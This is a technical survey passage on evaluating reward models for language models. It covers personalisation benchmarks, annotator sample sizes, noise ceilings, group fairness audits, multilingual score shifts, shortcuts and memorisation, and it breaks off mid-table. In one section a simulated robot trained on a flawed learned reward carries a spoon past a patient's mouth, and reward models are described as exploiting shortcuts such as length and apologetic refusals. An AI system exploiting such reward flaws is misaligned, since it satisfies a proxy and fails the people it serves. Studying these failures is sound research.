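Recruiting new annotators is expensive, and some benchmarks replace them with written preferences. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to the same request, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made it the best choice. One item pairs a request for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery" with a short, formal response, and a request for help explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop with a long, casual one.

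A strength of this design is that a reward model can't score above chance by ignoring the prompt. Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a model that always favours long answers, for example, gets exactly 50% of pairs right. RMGAP has 1,097 such items, and Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model set-ups on them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and picked the right response out of four 49.16% of the time. The abstract gives 49.27% as the best figure for that harder task, but that figure comes from Qwen3-235B, which was prompted to rank all four responses at once.

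Skywork's model and Qwen3-235B are nearly equal in accuracy, but Skywork's model is much more stable when a prompt is reworded. Testing each prompt in a single wording would not have shown this difference. Across three wordings with the same meaning, Skywork's model ranked the four responses in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing on real people. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them. The highest accuracy at picking the response that covered the points, in any of the three subject areas, was 75.94%, also from Gemini 3 Flash.

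That number is not a score for personalisation, because the reward models received no information about the user in the main test. If the two responses had differed only in personal taste, no model could have done reliably better than 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the users' points overlap with what people generally like. In their own human ratings, the rejected responses scored 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.89 to 4.97. A model can therefore get many of these pairs right by judging general quality, which it cannot do on RMGAP. Adding the user's past questions to the input made most models worse, unless another model first turned the questions into a list of likely wishes.

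Neither benchmark can replace a test on real annotators. RMGAP tests whether a model follows a stated preference, but real users leave most of their preferences unstated, would describe some of them wrongly, and care about things outside RMGAP's five dimensions of style. Their ratings are also harder to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match), and strong language models acting as judges did about as well. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because the trained human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

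Written preferences are still useful as a quick first filter. A developer who plans to describe each user in the prompt can drop any reward model that fails RMGAP, since such a model would probably ignore the descriptions. Passing is little evidence that the descriptions are true.

### How many annotators a test needs

Twenty choices by one person carry less information about a population than single choices by twenty people. If a reward model suits someone badly, it will tend to get many of their pairs wrong. The intra-annotator correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes (right or wrong) are for pairs from the same person. With m pairs per person,

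effective pairs = total pairs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Suppose 100 annotators judge 20 pairs each and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 2,000 pairs are worth about 1,026 independent ones. At 65% accuracy the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,026) = 2.9 percentage points.

Treating all 2,000 pairs as independent would give 2.1 points and make the result look more certain than it is.

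A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points in the model's accuracy from one person to the next. The true value has to come from the data, and a pilot with a few dozen people gives a rough idea. For the same ρ, other designs compare as follows:

| Annotators | Pairs each | Total pairs | Effective pairs | Margin at 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
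| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 | ±5.1 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,026 | ±2.9 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,667 | ±2.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 | ±2.3 points |

Collecting five times as many labels from the same 100 people helps about as much as spreading the original 2,000 labels over 400 people. With 100 annotators and this correlation, the labels can never be worth more than 100/0.05, or 2,000, independent pairs, however many are collected.

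A cluster bootstrap is simpler when annotators contribute unequal numbers of pairs. The developer draws annotators at random with replacement, keeps all of each drawn person's pairs, recalculates the result and repeats this a few thousand times. Raj used 4,000 repeats for the PRISM analysis. To compare two reward models, the developer should bootstrap the difference between their accuracies on the same pairs. Much of the variation between people affects both models and cancels out, so the test can detect smaller differences.

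### The noise ceiling

For a single pair, no fixed ranking can do better than match the majority preference. The noise ceiling is therefore the average majority share over all test pairs.

Developers usually know only how often two annotators agree. If a share p of people takes the majority side on every pair, two random people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Safe RLHF's crowdworkers agreed on helpfulness 69% of the time. If each worker independently chose the majority answer with the same probability p on every pair, p would be 0.81, and the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at predicting a worker's choice would be 81%. But the agreement rate would also be 69% if everyone agreed on 38% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and then the ceiling would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 69%. An agreement rate alone therefore only places the ceiling somewhere between the rate itself and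 p.

Narrowing the range requires several judges per pair, but averaging the share of judges in the majority can overestimate the ceiling. Suppose three people judge each pair by tossing coins. They will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67, or 75%, even though the true ceiling is 50%. A safer method is to leave out one judge per pair and measure how often the others' vote predicts that judge's choice. This underestimates the ceiling, but by less as the number of judges grows.

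The ceiling also depends on the annotators and the pairs they compare. In Bai et al., researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If the crowdworkers agreed with each other at the same rate, the ceiling on their data would be at most 75.5%, and the 72.6% that the Llama model reached after training on Anthropic's data would leave little room for improvement. HelpSteer3 excludes the most contested pairs, which raises the ceiling and may help explain why models score higher there.

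A personalised model can exceed this ceiling, but it is still limited by how consistently each person chooses. If someone repeats 80% of their choices when asked again, and is about equally sure of each, a perfect model could predict 89% of their choices. The repeated judgements that help to detect a criterion shift would also measure this consistency.

Where each pair has only one judge, as in PRISM, a developer can't measure either limit directly. Response times may help to identify close calls. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that quick choices often indicate strong preferences, but some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. They therefore compare times only within sets of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator. These comparisons can help a developer decide which pairs to send to more judges, but they don't supply a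 ceiling.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better language model

Evidence is mixed on whether reward models with higher test-set accuracy lead to better language model responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the tuned language model, and similarly accurate reward models gave different results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, were associated with worse results after RLHF.

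Malik and colleagues reported a much closer link for best-of-N sampling. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This makes sense because choosing the best of several finished responses is nearly what the benchmark tests. Most of the questions had right answers, so the result does not show that the benchmark predicts success where people's preferences differ.

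The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, around 60, so accuracy beyond a modest level didn't help. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of base models than the language model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. This happened with some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished model.

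The least encouraging results come from Rezk and colleagues, who studied personalised reward models in reward-guided decoding. This method adds the reward model's score for each candidate next token to the language model's own score. They checked whether the combined score still ranked people's preferred responses higher, and compared the results with ordinary pairwise accuracy. On PRISM, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the size of the language model. The personalised method that did best under the combined score was almost ten points below the pooled reward model in ordinary pairwise accuracy.

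They then evaluated the generated text itself by having the model write a title for a researcher's abstract and comparing it with the researcher's real title. Titles guided by three reward models, whose accuracies ranged from 66% to 85%, all scored about 46 out of 100 for word overlap with the real titles. Showing the language model similar examples of the researcher's earlier titles, without a reward model, scored 48.9. Yet one reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so developers should not evaluate a tuned language model with the reward model used to tune it.

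These findings are less contradictory than they look. Standard reward models learn from complete responses, but reward-guided decoding uses them to score fragments. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because a good title can share few words with the original. Rezk and colleagues didn't test best-of-N sampling, which they considered too slow for personalisation, so their results aren't evidence against it. Le and colleagues tested it with four responses per prompt from UltraFeedback. Their reward models with about 70% to 72% pairwise accuracy picked the best response 44% to 49% of the time, and those with 75% to 77% picked it 53% to 55% of the time.

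There is very little evidence either way for preferences that differ between people. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts results better than earlier personalised benchmarks, but its rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. These come from just six reward models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study also relied on a language model to judge the results.

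Accuracy on unseen annotators is still worth measuring first, because it takes little work and can rule out a reward model that scores near 50%. Deciding whether to deploy requires one more test, in which new people from the target population compare the tuned language model's responses with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. If 100 people judge 20 pairs each, with the same intra-annotator correlation of 0.05, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split.

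## Auditing a reward model group by group

A reward model that agrees with 65% of a population's choices might agree with 67% of the choices in a large group and only 55% in a small one. An auditor checks a finished model for such differences. This requires preference pairs from the people the model will serve and a record of each person's group, but not the training data.

### Agreement rate and disparity

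Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine reward models on PRISM using two measures:

agreement rate = share of a group's preference pairs on which the model and the person prefer the same response

disparity = highest group's agreement rate − lowest group's agreement rate

The agreement rate is pairwise accuracy within one group. If a model agrees with three groups 66%, 62% and 58% of the time, the disparity is 8 points. When someone gives two replies the same rating, the formula as written counts this as a preference for the second reply, so an auditor should leave ties out.

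An audit should report the lowest agreement rate of any group as well as the disparity between groups, because a model can have a low disparity and still be bad. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) calls a reward model fair if it performs about equally well for all groups, and a model that guesses at random would meet this definition.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Li and colleagues divided PRISM's participants by nine attributes, including age, education and ethnicity. The gaps were largest by religion and among the smallest by gender. Before drawing conclusions from these gaps, an auditor should know how large a gap would appear even if the model served every group equally well.

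| Attribute | Groups compared | People in the smallest group | Disparity across the nine models | Average disparity from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 points | about 13 points |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 points | about 4 points |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 points | about 3 points |

The last column is a rough estimate. It assumes that the model agrees with everyone 65% of the time on average, each person contributes 41 pairs (roughly PRISM's average), and the intra-annotator correlation is 0.05, as in the earlier sample-size examples. Chance produces such a large gap for religion because the highest and lowest of the ten rates tend to come from the smallest groups, whose rates vary most. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. Even if each person's pairs were independent, the average gap from chance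 would be about 7 points.

The religion gaps, which averaged 11.6 points across the nine models, are weak evidence that these models serve some religions worse than others. The evidence for location is better, because eight of the nine models had gaps above 5 points and every location had at least 43 people. However, those eight results are not independent, because the same participants supplied the choices each time.

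Li and colleagues also ran significance tests. One model, RISE-Judge, had a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, so a gap that large would not be surprising if the groups did not differ. Many of the other p-values were tiny, but they overstate the evidence because the chi-squared test does not account for clustering by person.

A permutation test avoids both problems. The auditor shuffles the group labels among people, keeping each person's pairs together, then recalculates the disparity and repeats the process a few thousand times. If 30% of the shuffles produce a disparity at least as large as the real one, the real one could easily be due to chance. The test automatically accounts for the number of groups, their sizes and the similarity between choices made by the same person.

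### Separating people from topics and noise

A gap that survives this test may still come from differences in what each group asked, since PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Suppose a model agrees with everyone 70% of the time on factual questions and 55% of the time on controversial ones. A group that asks 80% factual questions gets an agreement rate of 67%, and one that asks 40% gets 61%. The second group really is served worse, even though the model agrees with both groups equally often on each type of question.

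The auditor can check for this by calculating each group's agreement rate within each topic, then averaging across topics with the same weights for every group. In this example, the gap would disappear. Broad topic labels can still miss differences in difficulty, which may be large even between two questions about religion. A better check is to have members of every group judge the same pairs. PRISM does not allow this comparison because only one person judged each set of replies.

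If the gap remains on shared pairs, the groups may have different noise ceilings. Suppose the model agrees with 66% of group A's choices and 60% of group B's. If several people from each group judge each pair, the auditor can estimate the ceilings as in the previous section. If the ceilings are 75% for A and 62% for B, the model is 9 points below A's ceiling and only 2 below B's, so more labels from B would help little. If B's ceiling were also 75%, the model would be favouring responses that most of B's members reject, and retraining on their choices could help.

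Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of annotators around the world may explain the gaps. This is plausible but untested, since the annotators are mostly unknown. They also found a location gap of 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 points for Eurus-RM-7b, two 7-billion-parameter models that they describe as having the same base model but different preference data. The choice of preference data probably matters, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the annotators, the prompts and the responses.

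### Comparing scores with survey opinions

Some audits use opinions instead of preference pairs. In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as members of particular groups, and a reward model scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, and those written as a Buddhist averaged −7.2. But these are scores for language models' portrayals of the groups, which may be caricatures.

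Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used real people's answers instead. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 groups. Elle gave seven reward models each question with each possible answer, and turned the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

P(answer c) = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers.

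For answers with a natural order, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", Elle compared these percentages with a group's using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Alignment on a question with N answers is

1 − distance / (N − 1),

so 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a model scores three answers 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers were 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance would be 0.66 and the alignment 0.67.

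The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. Overall alignment depended mostly on the model, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM. The order of the groups was more stable across models on OpinionQA, where the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The order was less stable on PRISM, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

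Some of this stability may come from the method. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces a flat distribution, which is closer to a divided group than to a united one. With three answers, a completely flat model gets an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 40/30/30 and 0.65 with one that splits 80/10/10. People with extreme political views may often agree with each other, so a model that favors no answer could match them poorly. An auditor should therefore calculate the flat model's alignment with each group and look for differences that it doesn't explain. The seven models are also not independent, since three came from one developer, OpenAssistant, and all seven date from 2024 or earlier.

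In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, so differences in topic cannot explain a gap between groups, as they can with PRISM's preference pairs. Pew's samples are also more representative than a pool of crowdworkers. Survey alignment is useful for finding political slant in the scores, but it does not show which of two responses a person would choose. Someone who supports the death penalty may still prefer a balanced explanation of the arguments to a response that simply agrees.

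### Stereotype tests

Elle also tested whether the models gave higher scores to stereotypes. In one example from the BBQ dataset, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, except in versions with an extra sentence that answers the question.

On BBQ, the Beaver reward model never gave its highest score to "unknown", even when this was correct, while two OpenAssistant models tended to favour it. UltraRM did well on BBQ but preferred stereotyped sentences on a second dataset, StereoSet, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. StereoSet also includes nonsensical answers, such as a sentence about a dog in response to one about a man from the Middle East. Beaver chose these about as often as the other answers, so its lack of preference for stereotypes on StereoSet probably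 reflects poor comprehension more than fairness.

### Language as a group boundary

An audit can also group people by language, but comparing languages can measure two different things. It can test whether the model interprets Hindi responses as accurately as English ones, or whether the model predicts what Hindi speakers prefer.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second question with 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Native or near-native speakers judged the pairs, and twelve language models acting as judges tried to predict their choices. The median model's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie), was 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six languages.

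This does not show that the judges understand Hindi best. They predicted far fewer ties than the annotators did, and the annotators called only 2.0% of the Hindi pairs ties for overall quality, compared with 33.5% of the Urdu pairs. Only 15 annotators covered all seven languages, and a single annotator chose the label for each pair, so one or two people's habits could produce much of the difference. The English pairs also came from different models and included extra tasks. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the results to language alone.

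Agreement rates don't measure whether a reward model gives the same content higher scores in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring the same content in 23 languages with four reward models and four language-model judges. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models. On safety prompts, one Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But with a single cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

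Standard training doesn't prevent this shift, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The shift does no harm in best-of-N sampling if all N responses are in one language. But it matters for a filter that blocks responses below a fixed score, since more harmful Ukrainian text would get through. Subtracting a separate constant for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. But this requires knowing the language, and the detection tool often misidentified text that mixed English and Hindi.

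Most other multilingual evidence comes from translated English benchmarks. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues built *M-RewardBench* (2024) by machine-translating RewardBench into 23 languages and having people check the translations. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 3% on average for prompted language models and by more than 8% for scalar and implicit reward models. These figures may be out of date, because *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the models originally tested on this benchmark. The translated pairs kept their English labels, so the benchmark tests understanding but cannot show whether Hindi speakers, for example, have different preferences.

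The same limit applies to the evidence that reward models transfer well between languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On translated tests, the English-trained models beat those trained in the target language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average, but they did 11 to 14 points worse on Chinese chat. Part of the English advantage may come from avoiding translation errors in the training data. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) also found that a reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one from the same language, and in that study human judges confirmed the finding.

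Language is also a crude label for a population. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a cultural awareness benchmark that groups Spain and Mexico under Spanish. A good score on its Spanish portion would be weak evidence of how well a model works for the Mexican participants in PRISM, who wrote in English. To separate language from population, an auditor could ask bilingual people to judge the same pairs in both languages. Any consistent change in how often the model agrees with them would then come from the language, because the people stay the same.

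### A template for the audit report

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations when an audit finds no gap: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The audit report needs enough detail for readers to tell which one applies.

| Item | What to record | Mistake it helps prevent |
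|---|---|---|
| Groups | The groups that matter for the intended use, chosen before seeing any results | Searching many attributes and reporting only the widest gap |
| Sample | The number of people and pairs in each group, and how the auditor recruited them | Treating three people as a population |
| Agreement | Each group's agreement rate with a margin of error that allows for clustering by person, plus the lowest rate and the disparity | Approving a model that is equally poor for everyone |
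| Chance | The share of shuffles that give a disparity at least as large | Mistaking noise in small groups for unfairness |
| Shared pairs | Agreement rates on pairs that members of every group judged | Blaming the model's view of a group for a difference in topics |
| Noise ceiling | An estimate for each group, from several judges per pair | Collecting labels that cannot raise accuracy |
| Score levels | Average scores and acceptance rates for the same content in each language | Missing a shift that pairwise accuracy hides |
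| Opinions and stereotypes | Survey alignment next to a flat model's, and results from more than one stereotype test | Treating a model with no opinions, or poor comprehension, as fair |
| Verdict | For each group: a gap found, a gap above a stated size ruled out, or too little data to tell | Reporting an inconclusive test as a pass |

The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter. Suppose the threshold is 5 points, and the audit compares two groups of 100 people who judge 20 pairs each. With agreement rates near 65% and the same intra-annotator correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points. If the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7, so the auditor should report that there is too little data to tell whether it reaches the threshold.

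## Finding out why a reward model fails on new data

Suppose a reward model predicts 72% of its own annotators' choices but only 60% of a new population's. The new population may have different preferences, in which case the developer needs labels from them. But the model may also have learned a shortcut, or its training comparisons may have revealed little about the new comparisons. To address either of those problems, the developer needs labels on different prompts and responses, which the original annotators can often provide.

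### Shortcuts that work on the training data

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with preference in one dataset without causing it. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset usually won't reveal a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer there too.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a robot can often fail at its task even when its reward model ranks test pairs accurately. The researchers generated 52,326 preferences from a known reward function, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a simulated robot to maximise the model's scores. In one task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward. In most training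 examples the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score backward movement highly, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

Common shortcuts in text include length, formatting and stock phrases. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such cues and applies it to RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the benchmark's label every time it appeared, so a reward model could do well on those examples just by recognising apologies. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant, though the search may have been unable to express the right one.

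### What reward models memorise

For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for shortcuts in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment. They measured counterfactual memorisation, which for one preference pair is

average probability of the correct choice after training with the pair − average probability after training without it.

Suppose a reward model gives a person's actual choice a probability of 0.95 if it was trained on that pair and 0.40 if it was not. The memorisation is the difference, 0.55. Other people's choices led the model to favour the other response, so it had to learn this choice from the pair itself. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the memorisation is only 0.05, and the model could have predicted the choice without training on the pair.

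The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 subsets of each dataset, keeping each person's pairs together. Each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five. They also measured 84 features of each response, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They then used a small network to predict memorisation from these features and the datasets' records of people and responses.

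In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models wrote the responses. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they learned to recognise each one's style and to score some styles higher. People tended to prefer the same styles, so this helped on average. But when someone preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did much worse unless that pair was in their training data. They would probably also misjudge responses from a new language model whose style resembles that of an unpopular one.

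One language model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so this shortcut was not available. Instead, memorisation was high for people with no education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no clear difference in these people's English or topics, and treat the result as memorisation of how the dataset was built. But only about 2% of users, some 15 people, had this level of education and came from the first wave. That is too few to separate the effect of education from that of recruitment wave, or to rule out that less educated people have different preferences.

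Memorisation was also greatest on pairs where the person had a strong preference, but the reward models got little better at recognising strong preferences in pairs they hadn't trained on. Memorising these easy pairs lowers the training loss without the model learning much. In PRISM, the loss included a term that encouraged wider score gaps on strong preferences, which may partly explain this, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

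On new pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple rules, giving higher scores to longer responses and to those that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, which included very short preferred responses, some of a single word. Accuracy on pairs about politically charged topics was middling whether or not the models had trained on them. The researchers suggest that people disagree about these pairs. If so, a pair that the model gets right only after training on it is probably an exception to one of the simple rules, while one that stays difficult after training is more likely to be a matter of taste.

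These results are associations, and the figure for any single pair is noisy because it comes from only five held-out runs. The models were also trained for three passes over the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. A 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Few developers can afford 25 training runs. A cheaper check is to take pairs on which several judges clearly agree, and compare the model's accuracy where they chose the longer response with its accuracy where they chose the shorter one. If it scores 85% on the first group and 55% on the second, it is relying on length or on something that goes with length. A single label per pair is not enough, because it may reflect a minority choice, which even a perfect reward model would get wrong.

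### Qualities that usually go together

A reward model can also fail because its training data never separated two qualities that people care about. For example, truthful responses also tend to follow instructions, so the data may not show which quality matters more.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, which rates responses on both qualities. They replaced the original labels with choices computed from a formula,

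score = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction following,

so that disagreement between annotators could not affect the results. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two qualities ranged from 0 to 0.9. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training set. The other used only pairs in conflict, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

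| Correlation in training | Accuracy in-distribution | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder to begin with because the two differences partly cancel out, which accounts for the 4.8-point gap in the top row. Correlation causes the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%, which barely shows up in the in-distribution test.

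When both qualities favour the same response, any positive weights give the right answer, so only conflicting pairs show how much each quality counts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in conflict is

1/2 − arcsin(correlation)/π,

or 50% at a correlation of 0 and 14% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63, so ordinary preference data can have this problem. It shows up as low accuracy on conflicting pairs even when the annotators and their instructions haven't changed.

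### When people's aims shape their prompts

The problem gets worse when different people produce different kinds of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which we can infer from the choices in a dataset what people would choose on other text. One condition is the absence of unobserved confounding, which means that no unrecorded factor influences both the text a person sees and the response they prefer. The medical experts who prefer jargon in the earlier example violate this condition if nobody records who is an expert.

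Besides recording annotators' expertise, researchers need experts to judge lay questions and lay people to judge specialist ones. This overlap cannot be exact with text, because almost every prompt and response is unique, but it is enough for each group to see every relevant combination of underlying qualities.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a version of HH-RLHF with separate artificial labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on every pair. Each hypothetical annotator cared about one or the other, and the researchers varied how often that aim matched the type of prompt. At 50%, aim and prompt type are unrelated. At 100%, annotators who care about helpfulness judge only ordinary requests, and those who care about harmlessness judge only attempts to provoke harmful replies. The difficult test cases are those where aim and prompt type don't match, such as predicting which reply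 to a provocation an annotator would choose for helpfulness alone.

They compared three designs, all of which received the annotator's aim as an input. The base model adds the aim to its representation of the text and passes both through one network. The multihead model has a shared network that turns the text into a list of numbers and, for each aim, a separate small network, or head, that turns those numbers into a score. The shared network lets the model use what it learns about text from one group when scoring for the other.

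The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared list of numbers. Training changes the shared part to make guessing harder, using

total loss = preference loss − λ · guessing loss,

where λ sets the strength of this pressure. Because aim and prompt type go together in the training data, this discourages the model from using prompt type as a shortcut. Accuracy on mismatched cases was as follows.

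| Share of training pairs where aim matches prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt type coincided completely, every design scored 64% to 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. The adversarial model did slightly worse than the others. The training data contained no examples of what either group would choose on the other's prompts, and changing the design could not supply them.

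At 80%, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points. But it was already 3.7 points ahead at 50%, where there was no confounding to correct, so most of its lead came from being a better model in general. The guessing network's own contribution is the adversarial model's lead over the multihead model, which grew from 0.8 points at 50% to 2.7 at 80%.

Adding mismatched data helped the adversarial model most. Raising the share of mismatched pairs from zero to 10% (about 3,000 of 30,000) increased its accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the base model. Developers rarely know each annotator's aim, so these gains may be hard to reproduce in practice.

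A developer can check for missing overlap between annotator groups and prompt types by tabulating the reward model's accuracy for each combination of the two. If accuracy is low mainly for combinations that were rare in training, missing overlap is a likely cause.

### Comparisons that do not cover the new ones

A preference dataset can only show whether people like a feature if that feature differs between the two responses in a pair. If the responses in every pair are equally formal, the dataset can't show whether people like formality. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes measurable preferences, the features that vary within pairs, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people choose.

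The method converts both responses to lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but showed them different kinds of response pairs. PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question, because they came from 21 models. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues, because one model was prompted to express diverse values. Much of the contrast between the two datasets' results comes from these differences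 in the responses, so it may not mean that the two groups of people care about different things.

The preferences expressed in different datasets sometimes conflict. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A reward model trained on one dataset could therefore be wrong about refusals in the other. This doesn't prove that the people disagree, because the prompts and instructions also differ.

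Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to measure how well one set of comparisons prepares a model for another. They identify two quantities that affect how easily a reward model learns. One is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. If the gap is 0.85 and the model's estimate of it is off by 0.5, the model still ranks the responses correctly. If the gap is 0.2, the same error can reverse the order.

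Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons settle the questions that the target comparisons raise. Take two scoring rules, f and g, that the model could have learned, and compare the score gaps they assign to each pair:

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (average squared disagreement on training pairs) / (average squared disagreement on target pairs).

When connectivity is near zero, there are two rules that nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the target pairs, so the training data provides little basis for choosing the right one. The guaranteed limit on the error in estimated score gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity.

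For example, suppose training and target pairs vary equally in length, but the average squared difference in formality is 0.01 in training and 1 in the target data. If the two features are unrelated and the model is linear, connectivity is 0.01. A rule that rewards formality and one that penalises it would look nearly the same in training.

A developer can calculate connectivity for a linear layer on top of a frozen language model from prompts and responses alone, before paying for any labels. In simulations, low connectivity reliably coincided with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

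Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including SHP, which comes from Reddit. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a strong public reward model.

| Trained on | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
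| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
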